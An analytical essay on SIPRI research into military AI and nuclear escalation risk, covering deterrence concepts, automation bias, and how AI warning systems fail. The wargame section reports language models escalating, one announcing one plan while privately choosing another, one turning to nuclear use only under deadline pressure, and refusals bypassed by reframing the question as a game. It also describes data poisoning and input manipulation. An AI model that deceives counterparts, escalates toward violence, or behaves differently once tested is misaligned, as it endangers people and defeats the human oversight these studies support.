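# Vladislav Chernavskikh on AI, nuclear escalation and strategic stability

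## Chernavskikh's work and the concepts it uses

Vladislav Chernavskikh studies nuclear weapons policy at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has worked on armed conflict and arms control since 1966. Since 2024 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about how military use of artificial intelligence (AI) affects the risk of nuclear war. The nine states with nuclear weapons are China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernizing their nuclear forces and have shown interest in military AI.

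Chernavskikh came to the subject from arms control. According to his SIPRI profile, he holds master's degrees from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and worked on non-proliferation and arms control as a research associate at the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow. Before that, he was a research assistant at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and an intern at the United Nations disarmament office. SIPRI's *Weapons of mass destruction* page now lists him as a Researcher. When the most recent of the papers below came out, he was still a Research Assistant focusing on nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation.

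### The four papers

1. September 2024. Chernavskikh, in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, writing alone, asks where advanced AI could technically go in nuclear forces, and what will drive or slow its adoption.
2. March 2025. Fei Su, Chernavskikh and Wilfred Wan, in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, ask whether current efforts to govern military AI can deal with its use in nuclear forces. They find no framework made for that purpose.
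3. June 2025. Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, then a SIPRI researcher on AI governance, ask in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* how military AI affects the chance that a war turns nuclear.
4. October 2025. Su, Wan, Lora Saalman and Chernavskikh, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, ask how far states agree about the risks, what they mean by "human control", and what they could practically do next.

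The German Federal Foreign Office funded three of these, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the June 2025 paper. They synthesize official documents, news reports and other people's research.

The June 2025 paper is the one most concerned with escalation, and most of it is about AI outside nuclear systems. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment doesn't cover the software that predicts where an enemy's tanks are heading, or the drone that flies into a bomber base, and either of these could help lead a government to consider a launch. Chernavskikh and Palayer regard this indirect route as relatively underexplored.

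### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening any attacker with nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if a state can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, which is called second-strike capability. This capability depends on weapons that are hard to find or destroy, such as submarines and mobile missiles, and on a command system that still works after an attack.

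Counterforce is the targeting of an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear forces. A counterforce attack can use nuclear or conventional weapons. An accurate conventional missile can destroy a launcher or a radar, which is one reason AI in conventional weapons is relevant to nuclear war.

Under a launch-on-warning posture, a state's leaders can fire their missiles once sensors detect an attack, before it lands. A state may adopt this posture if it fears losing its missiles on the ground. Russia and the United States both keep forces ready to launch within minutes. US officials tend to speak of "launch under attack", by which they mean that several independent sensors have detected the attack. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh call this term misleading, because the US missiles would still launch before any incoming warhead had exploded.

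It is also not entirely clear which states belong in this group. In June, Chernavskikh and Palayer placed China among the slower states because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically stores its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime. Four months later, Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh reported a US claim that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and a statement by Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese rocket force, that China can react "within a few minutes". This is weak evidence, since it comes from a rival state and a retired officer, but it makes the June grouping look provisional.

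Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders, and carry orders to nuclear forces. A policy of launch on warning depends on the accuracy of their warnings. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh report that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command-and-control systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces. So if a Chinese and a US official both promised to limit AI "in NC3", they might mean different things.

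### How a conventional war turns nuclear

Nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional conflict grows until nuclear weapons are used. Following earlier literature, Chernavskikh and Palayer divide it into three kinds according to what the escalating state intended.

- Deliberate escalation is escalation that a state intends. A government that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to stop an offensive, or to frighten its enemy into ending the fighting.
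- Inadvertent escalation follows when a state did not expect its action to escalate the conflict, probably because it crossed a rival's threshold without realizing. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike was aimed at the Nur Khan air base, which lies near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. No nuclear use followed. But Pakistan could have taken the strike for an attack on its nuclear command, whatever India had in mind.
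- Accidental escalation comes from mistaken or unauthorized actions. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and indicated an incoming US missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to report it. Had the alarm gone up the chain and set off a launch, the war would have begun by accident.

Some cases fit two of these labels. Chernavskikh and Palayer's examples of deliberate escalation include a state that strikes first because its assessments suggest that a nuclear attack on it is imminent. If a faulty program produced a false assessment, the leader would still mean to launch, so the escalation would be deliberate, but it would also be a mistake. Much of the worry about AI concerns cases like this, where a person makes the decision but relies on bad information.

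States differ in how much provocation would lead them to use nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States reserve the right to use them first against a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones, while a state with a no-first-use policy, such as China, may be less inclined to escalate. Alliances also matter, because a nuclear-armed state may have to respond to an attack on an ally. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so each has reason to fear fallout on its own territory, but the short flight times between them also give leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real. The same software could therefore be tolerable in one rivalry and dangerous in another, which is why Chernavskikh and Palayer want researchers to study particular crisis scenarios.

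### Two definitions of strategic stability

The June and October 2025 papers both warn that AI may undermine strategic stability, but they define the term differently. Chernavskikh and Palayer define it as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh use Edward Warner's broader definition, which includes both crisis stability (the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first) and arms race stability ("the absence of incentive to build up a nuclear force").

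The choice of definition can change whether an event counts as destabilising. China is enlarging its arsenal, and Chernavskikh and Palayer think one cause is probably concern about advanced US conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. That build-up is already a sign of instability under the broader definition, but under the narrow one it might even improve stability, since a state with more missiles has less reason to fear losing them all and so less reason to fire early. In practice the two papers differ less than their definitions suggest, because Chernavskikh and Palayer also worry about states expanding their forces in response to AI. They fear that expansion and looser rules for nuclear use leave more room for misreading an opponent's red lines.

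Arms race stability was weak by 2026 for reasons that have little to do with AI. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in early February. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Russia could in theory load hundreds more warheads onto missiles and bombers it already deploys. Its modernization programmes and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine have contributed to decisions in France, the United Kingdom and the United States to enlarge their arsenals. Attributing an arms build-up to AI requires separating its effect from these other causes.

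### Rule-based AI, machine learning and foundation models

"AI" covers very different kinds of program, and claims that nuclear forces already use it are true of only some of them. The Soviet Union and the United States put rule-based AI, which follows rules written by its developers, into their nuclear command systems during the cold war. According to Chernavskikh, early-warning systems use these programs to identify a missile launch and work out its trajectory from satellite or ground sensor data, then pass the result to human operators to check. Other rule-based programs help to transmit launch orders or to target and guide missiles. Such programs are fast and predictable, and an engineer can trace an output back to the rule that produced it, but people have to keep rewriting the rules as circumstances change.

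In machine learning, developers run an algorithm repeatedly over a large set of data instead of writing the rules themselves. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs match the expected ones. A model trained on enough satellite photographs with the launchers marked can pick out launchers in new photographs. Using the trained model on new data is called inference. Some models keep adjusting their parameters after deployment, so the program in use may differ from the one its engineers tested. Over the past decade, the dominant method has been deep learning, which uses many-layered networks to capture more complicated patterns in images, speech, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals.

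Foundation models are large, general-purpose deep learning models. They are based on the transformer, a design Google introduced in 2017. Developers first train a foundation model on an enormous amount of data and can then specialize it with a much smaller dataset, a step called fine-tuning. Large language models, which produce text, are one type of foundation model. Foundation models are attractive to a military because it can adapt one general model to many jobs at relatively low cost, although initial training and running the model still require a lot of computing power.

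The long history of automation in nuclear warning is a poor guide to how machine learning would behave there. Operators could, at least in principle, look up the rule that triggered an alarm in a rule-based system, but a deep network has no such rule. Its reliability also depends on the data it was trained on.

### Where AI can enter

Chernavskikh and Palayer identify three areas in which military AI could raise the risk of escalation. One is NC3, where AI might help to detect threats, choose targets or inform a decision on nuclear use. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh accept that this could have a benefit, since faster processing of warning data might give leaders more time to respond. There is little public evidence about actual plans. Chernavskikh attributes this to the secrecy around nuclear programmes and infers states' interests partly from what they say about AI in defence generally.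 This approach is reasonable, but a state's general interest in AI for defence doesn't establish that it has put machine learning into a nuclear warning system.

Another possible use of AI is in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. The standard example is Russia's Poseidon, also known as Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that it will "reportedly" operate autonomously when deployed. The claim is tentative, and the two works they cite for it date from 2019 and 2023. Poseidon shows that a state has wanted an uncrewed nuclear weapon, but it is much weaker evidence of how far such a weapon would rely on machine learning. Autonomy in a delivery vehicle also differs from autonomy in the decision to launch, since a person could order Poseidon to sea and leave only the navigation to software. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh nevertheless suggest in their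 October 2025 report that states might consider limits or bans on AI in nuclear delivery systems.

The June 2025 paper is mainly about the remaining area, AI in non-nuclear military systems. These systems matter because of entanglement, the sharing of launchers, sensors, bases or command systems between nuclear and conventional forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer imagine a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system serving both kinds of force. The attacker may only want to blind its enemy's conventional army, but the enemy finds its nuclear warning failing too and responds as if its deterrent were under attack.

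Within this area they focus on two uses. The first is decision-support systems, which are software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human decision maker. These systems could distort what leaders believe during a crisis, especially if automation bias leads people to accept the output without scrutiny. The second is autonomy in conventional weapons and surveillance with counterforce potential, which could make a state fear for its second-strike capability.

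Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI introduces new risks, worsens existing ones, or fundamentally alters the nature of nuclear escalation. They describe their paper as a first step and do not choose, but their wording mostly favours the view that AI makes old dangers worse. They write that it may "amplify the existing risks" of entanglement, and they point out that armed forces have long faced automation bias. The case for a deeper change rests on their claim that AI can alter where, how and by whom critical military decisions are made. Governments could adapt existing hotlines and notification agreements if AI worsens familiar dangers, but a new kind of escalation might call for measures they have yet to design.

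## Why AI may fail or be deceived in nuclear warning and command systems

AI's effect on the danger of nuclear war depends partly on whether it works and whether governments trust it enough to install it. In his September 2024 paper, Chernavskikh argues that nuclear-armed states want machine learning, including foundation models, for warning, surveillance and planning. But the programs produce errors that are hard to trace, attackers can corrupt them, and building them takes data and hardware that some states lack. These weaknesses matter most where one error could be catastrophic, so he expects policymakers to give them particular weight in nuclear systems. He thinks adoption is not inevitable and "will certainly not be ubiquitous".

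Most of Chernavskikh's evidence about what states want comes from outside nuclear forces. India was planning 50 surveillance satellites with AI and studying deep learning for radar. The US Department of Defense was looking for ways to use AI to track cruise and hypersonic missiles, and Russia was reportedly developing an AI control function for its S-500 air-defence system. Several navies were working on submarine detection. China's military reportedly used Baidu's language model, Ernie Bot, in combat simulations.

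Chernavskikh does not call any of this a fully operational capability, because much of it was experimental and the newer systems had narrow tasks. The example closest to nuclear warning comes from Rhombus Power, a private US company, which said it had alerted US government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. However, this is the company's claim about its own product, and it did not name the customers.

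### Mistaken outputs and opaque reasoning

A foundation model can hallucinate, which means it produces a fluent but false answer that nothing in its training data supports. Image models make comparable mistakes. If a model sorting satellite photographs during a crisis misidentified a column of fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base, its operators would have a false report that a rival was preparing to fire. The chief technology officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency suggested treating generative AI, which produces text or images, as a "crazy, drunk friend".

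Analysts could catch an AI system's mistakes more easily if they could see what led to them. Chernavskikh explains that the more parameters a model has, the harder it is to trace how an input led to an output, and foundation models typically have billions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar whom Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh cite, worries that this opacity would make people doubt a nuclear control system's output in an emergency. They might ignore a correct warning, or accept a false one because they have no time to check it.

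Techniques for explaining a model's output existed in 2024, but they tended to reduce the model's performance. Chernavskikh acknowledged that research might remove this obstacle, and cited work by the AI company Anthropic, which had found recognizable concepts inside one of its models.

Models have since become far more capable and make fewer errors on many technical tasks, but progress in making them less opaque has been slower. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for software that combines radar, satellite images, video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The DIU requires "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (a record of where the data came from).

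It is sensible to ask for explanations and confidence scores, but explanations are hard to verify because a model can produce a plausible one that does not match the computation behind its answer. Confidence scores are easier to test. When a model reports 90 per cent confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten. Engineers can check this against recorded missile launches, but there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks to check it against.

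### Too few nuclear crises to learn from

The shortage of examples is a problem for training as well as testing. There have been few nuclear crises, and even fewer under conditions like today's, with several nuclear rivals. Chernavskikh expects this to make AI error-prone and unpredictable when it advises commanders. Every crisis between nuclear-armed states has also ended without nuclear use, so there is no example of the outcome the advice is meant to prevent. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh write that the shortage pushes developers towards large language models, and they report doubts about whether these models can give sound advice under pressure.

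This problem affects launch detection much less. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi adds that AI could spot a faulty sensor from unusual readings, which would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. So machine learning might well make some warnings more reliable. Deciding whether a real launch is an attack is harder, because it depends on political and military context that the program may lack.

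The two tasks differ in how well they can be tested. By a statistical rule of thumb, a program that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence). It would therefore take about 3,000 flawless trials to support a claim that the program errs less than once in a thousand cases. Engineers might collect 3,000 recordings of missile tests and space launches, although these would not show what a massed attack looks like. There have been far too few nuclear crises to test a program this way. Simulated crises could make up the number, but they contain their designers' assumptions. Chernavskikh raises a related worry that AI in wargames may repeat known information without adding insight.

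Governments also deliberately withhold some of the relevant information. Under strategic ambiguity, a state describes its red lines clearly enough to deter an attack but vaguely enough to keep its options open. For example, a state might promise a nuclear response to any threat to its "existence", leaving a rival's software to estimate whether bombing one radar station would cross that line. A better language model would interpret the statement more skilfully, but the statement does not contain the answer, and the state's own leaders may not have decided.

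Training on classified data could fill some gaps. But few people can see such data, even within national security, which makes the model harder to check and raises the question of who is accountable for its advice. Data can also be wrong or out of date. Agahi's example is the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She attributes it to relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence. If she is right, a more accurate model might not have helped.

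### Poisoned data, false inputs and stolen information

The errors described so far happen by accident. A rival can also cause them deliberately.

- Data poisoning is tampering with the data that developers use to train a system. A threat-recognition model that learned from corrupted examples might overlook a real danger or flag a harmless object. Because the model is opaque, its operators might not find out until a crisis.
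- Input manipulation leaves the model alone and feeds it false or altered data while it is running. Spoofing a sensor is one form. The software can work exactly as its designers intended and still describe an attack that is not happening.
- Theft of model data exposes secrets. An attacker who extracts information about the training data could learn what a state knows about its enemies' forces. Knowing how the system operates could also help the attacker deceive it.

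Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than malfunction. Two independent sensors are unlikely to develop the same random fault at the same moment, so each is a good check on the other, but an adversary may try to mislead both. If one model merges all the feeds before anyone sees them, a corrupted model could also undo the benefit of having several sensors.

Chernavskikh reports that strengthening a model against these attacks often makes it worse at detecting novel threats. Roughly, developers harden a model by training it to ignore small changes in its input that an attacker might have made. But a new missile may differ from familiar ones in similarly small ways, and the hardened model may then misclassify it. His source is a 2021 study of AI in cyber defence, so applying the finding to missile warning is partly an analogy. If the trade-off carries over, a state that mainly fears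 a faked attack would want a different model from a state that mainly fears missing a real attack.

This obstacle remains in late 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) cites an Anthropic report on attempts by states and other groups to use advanced AI for cyber operations. Defenders also have AI, and Scharre and Depp (2026) mention in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is still making progress in using it for NC3 cybersecurity.

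The DIU's call also requires that the software contain no publicly catalogued flaw of critical or high severity. This standard covers ordinary bugs, but a model trained on poisoned data could still meet it, because poisoning need not leave any bug in the code. The DIU's requirement that companies document their training and test data is more relevant to poisoning, though documentation only helps if somebody can recognize the bad examples.

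### What military researchers and officials admit

Chernavskikh shows that people in several military establishments knew about these limits. Researchers at the Russian defence ministry said that current models' poor transparency, interpretability, robustness and controllability seriously constrained the use of AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Chinese defence experts wrote that their military could not yet build sufficiently trustworthy AI, and called this a roadblock. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said that most commercial systems based on large language models were not mature enough to meet her department's principles.

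The Russian evidence is the most useful of the three because it is about nuclear forces. For both Russia and China, however, Chernavskikh relies on Western institutes' surveys of publicly available writings, and the researchers whose work they survey do not decide what their governments buy. Someone who says AI is not trustworthy *yet* may also still want to install it as soon as it is.

Some Chinese experts have been more optimistic. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance could give decision makers more credible information when rivals distrust each other. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

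### Chips, data and industry

Chernavskikh also argues that a state that puts AI into its nuclear forces will want to control the whole system, but few states have the resources to build a foundation model by themselves. By the end of 2023, developers in the United States had created 109 foundation models, compared with 20 in China and 8 in the United Kingdom. According to a study from January 2021, the United States accounted for 39 per cent of the value of the global semiconductor supply chain, and allied states and regions accounted for another 53 per cent. Only Japan and the Netherlands supplied the photolithography machines needed for advanced AI chips.

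Russia could not produce sophisticated microelectronics at home. When Western sanctions tightened after February 2022, its government scaled back its AI plans to build a domestic chip industry first. China faced strict US controls on chipmaking technology and was trying to expand its own production. Chernavskikh concludes that for some nuclear-armed states, advanced AI may cost too much or offer too little operational value to justify the effort.

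This argument works well for training large foundation models but is much weaker for warning and surveillance. Chernavskikh notes in the same paper that the models militaries already use tend to need far less computing power, and that even armed forces that adopt foundation models are unlikely to run them on leading-edge chips. A shortage of the best chips could stop Russia from matching the top US language models and still leave it able to use machine learning in its radars.

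Open-weight models have weakened the argument further. Their developers publish the parameters, so a state can download a model, fine-tune it on its own data and run it on its own computers without paying for the initial training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a prominent one, R1, in January 2025. A nuclear force that used such a model would save money but make the poisoning problem worse, because it would not have controlled the original training data and could not fully inspect the model.

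Chip controls still hinder states that want to train large models or run them at scale. US policy on these controls has shifted since 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a new rule on the worldwide spread of AI technology and, in the same announcement, strengthened its chip-related export controls.

The United States has little difficulty getting access to the AI industry. Saalman lists the US national laboratories' use of OpenAI's models among the places where AI may be entering the nuclear enterprise. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

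### AI in nuclear command systems by late 2026

Chernavskikh also expected practical difficulties to slow adoption. Old military equipment would need extensive modification to work with foundation models, and some experts thought states would keep rule-based AI in nuclear systems because the consequences of failure would be so severe. US officials have wanted to move faster. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, said that advanced AI would "improve our deterrence posture", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He also praised AI for helping to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, which Chernavskikh and his colleagues would recognize as a possible source of entanglement.

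GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technologies, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies keep intelligence data to themselves. This resembles the integration problem Chernavskikh described. Correll also said AI would not replace humans for key decisions.

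Outside observers disagree about how far militaries have adopted AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that this use was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Three months later the Nuclear Threat Initiative called AI's potential role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". Much of the disagreement comes from what they count as nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, any of which could shape what leaders believe in a crisis. It also campaigns for safety reviews of nuclear systems, and it names no nuclear command system that already depends on machine learning.

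The US examples in Saalman's February 2026 survey include diagnostics for NC3 equipment and maintenance planning for B-52 bombers, where a mistake would be unlikely to start a war. These examples roughly fit Chernavskikh's argument, but China fits it less well. In October 2025, Saalman and her co-authors wrote that AI was not yet directly associated with efforts to build the early-warning systems that launch on warning requires. Four months later, her survey listed radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI for decision making and situational awareness. China publishes little about its NC3, so she relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports, which are better evidence of what engineers are developing than of what is in service.

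US demand for AI is most explicit in missile defence. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, states that missile tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to cope with faster and more manoeuvrable weapons. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, likewise presents the DIU's project as a response to confusion in missile defence, and the DIU does not describe it as part of NC3. But a program that identifies missile threats does much the same work as nuclear early warning. The DIU wants new data on screen within five seconds, or two if possible, and the software to feed automated command-and-control workflows as well as human operators.

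## Decision time, automation bias and human control

A government can promise that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and keep the promise, while software does most of the work leading up to the decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer think decision-support systems are dangerous largely for this reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Decision-support systems shape what leaders see in a crisis.
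2. The outputs come quickly and are hard to trace, so people often lack the time or the means to check them.
3. People tend to accept outputs that they cannot check.
4. A leader can therefore keep formal authority over a launch and still lack the conditions for exercising judgement.

Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that even a system that makes no recommendations can push its users towards escalation by how it words and formats information. For example, a map influences the decision if it marks a doubtful sighting of a missile launcher in the same red as a confirmed one. The fluency of conversational systems can also lead operators to overestimate them.

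The third step is automation bias. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a study of the US Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They add that even operators who fully understand a system may have too little time or too much data to check it.

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan warn that operators may also trust a system too little and so dismiss a correct report of an attack. Neither paper measures how often people who handle nuclear warnings trust a system too much or too little, so the third step rests on experience from other settings.

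### Reading intentions

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish puzzles from mysteries. Working out where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle, because the missile follows physical laws and engineers can check the answer. Whether a rival government is bluffing is a mystery, because software can only infer intentions from actions. They think AI is good at puzzles but much worse at mysteries. This is a serious weakness in nuclear crises, where deterrence depends on each side reading the other's signals correctly.

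Their example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report the false alarm of 1983. Petrov later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was judging American intentions, which the satellites could not observe.

One case is weak evidence. Another officer might have passed the alarm on, and doubting a real attack would have been a terrible mistake. The Soviet warning system, Oko, was also new, which made it easier to distrust. An officer would probably find it harder to overrule software that had been right for ten years.

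Chernavskikh and Palayer also write that AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a model can output a low confidence estimate. But such estimates are hard to test because there have been few crises to check them against.

### What an alarm is worth

A worked example shows how much depends on reading intentions. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, so it gives a false negative (a missed attack) 1 per cent of the time. On a day without an attack, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving a false positive (a false alarm), which works out at about one every three years. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day before the alarm sounds, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the alarm is real:

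P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

In quiet times *p* might be 1 in 100,000, and an alarm then means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. In a severe crisis *p* might be 1 in 100, and an alarm from the same sensor means about a 91 per cent chance. Better engineering that cut false alarms tenfold would raise the quiet-time figure only from 1 to 9 per cent.

The example also shows how software outside the nuclear forces can affect a nuclear decision. Suppose a program for predicting enemy behaviour misclassifies a military exercise as preparation for war, and a leader therefore believes that *p* is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000. The next false alarm will then look 91 per cent likely to be real, even though the warning system itself uses no AI.

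A more sensitive sensor misses fewer attacks but usually produces more false alarms. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh point out that fear of missing an attack, such as a stealthy high-precision strike, may drive states to adopt more AI.

### Language models in wargames

Chernavskikh and Palayer cite *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) to support the claim that AI might favour escalation. They write that language models in the study often chose more escalatory options than human participants. But the study had no human participants. Its only comparison with people is a remark that humans in earlier wargames and real situations tended to be more cautious.

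Rivera and colleagues had a single language model play all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 turns. On each turn, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over a whole game.

Nuclear use varied widely between models. In the scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear actions made up about 0.2 per cent of the choices of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose none in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without training to follow instructions or avoid harm chose them 7 per cent of the time, once with the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." Training made a large difference, so saying only that AI escalates would oversimplify the results.

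*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The experts worked in 48 teams, and the models simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 actions at rates statistically indistinguishable from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

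The most violent options in this game were conventional strikes and an invasion, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. It shows that models can respond to instructions in unexpected ways. When the briefing included the president's priorities, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's behavior.

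Those models are now far out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred but were rare, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

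Deadlines changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against rivals without a time limit but only 33 per cent with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 per cent. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look safe. Each model played just 12 games against rivals, so the exact percentages mean little, but the reversal is large enough to justify testing models under time pressure.

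Payne's games also complicate the contrast between puzzles and mysteries, because the models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and would do next. But those opponents were other language models, so success against them is weak evidence that a model could read a human leader.

Other recent work suggests that results depend on the choice of model and the wording of the question. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal is therefore a poor safeguard. *The Nuclear Decision-Making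 Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

The experiments of Rivera, Lamparth and Payne share a limitation as evidence for Chernavskikh and Palayer's argument. The models play the leaders or their advisers, and no human leader decides whether to follow a model's advice. A test for automation bias would need a human to make that decision, preferably with some of the advice deliberately wrong.

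### Launch on warning, sole authority and distance

Russia and the United States combine launch on warning with sole authority, so one person can order a nuclear strike and might have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. France also gives its president sole authority but has no launch-on-warning policy, so a French president who suspects a false alarm can wait.

China may require a collective decision to use nuclear weapons, and in India only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorize their use. Both countries typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. Someone is also more likely to doubt a warning when a council decides than when one person does, but this advantage shrinks if every member has read the same AI-generated assessment.

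The distance between adversaries also affects how long they have to decide. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30–45 seconds to assess whether an incoming BrahMos, the supersonic cruise missile India used in May 2025, carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in making India's attack sound reckless, so the figure is uncertain, but even several times as long would be too short to hold a meeting.

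They think this gives Pakistan an incentive to use AI to respond faster. Software might identify the type of missile within seconds, but a radar track doesn't show what is inside the warhead. With a faster system, Pakistan could therefore reach a decision sooner but still not know what the warhead contains. During the conflict, leaders also had to deal with AI-generated deepfakes and disinformation, so software was affecting what people believed outside military systems too.

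Russia and China are both much further from the United States, which usually allows more time to decide. This advantage is smaller for US bases in the Asia-Pacific and the High North.

### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Faster software could also reduce the pressure on leaders. Suppose a long-range missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and AI cuts the time needed to analyse the warning from five minutes to one. The missile's flight time is unchanged, so the leader has four more minutes to decide. For this kind of warning, this is a good objection to Chernavskikh and Palayer, provided the analysis is accurate.

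It is less convincing for conventional war, which is their main concern. There, both sides can use AI to plan and strike faster, so each has less time to understand one move before the next. The British defence ministry's AI strategy warns of "machine-speed escalation". Neither SIPRI paper measures decision times, so they don't show which effect is larger.

The extra minutes also help only if somebody uses them for checking. In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". A state could apply this principle by requiring its commanders to use any time saved by AI for deliberation. No plausible gain in analysis speed would give Pakistan time to deliberate within 45 seconds.

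### What states have promised

Most official commitments are about keeping a "human in the loop", which means that a person must make or approve a critical decision. By October 2025, five of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind.

| State | Position by October 2025 |
|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Committed in 2022 to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
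| Pakistan | Endorsed the same wording in September 2024 |
| China | President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden stressed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024 |
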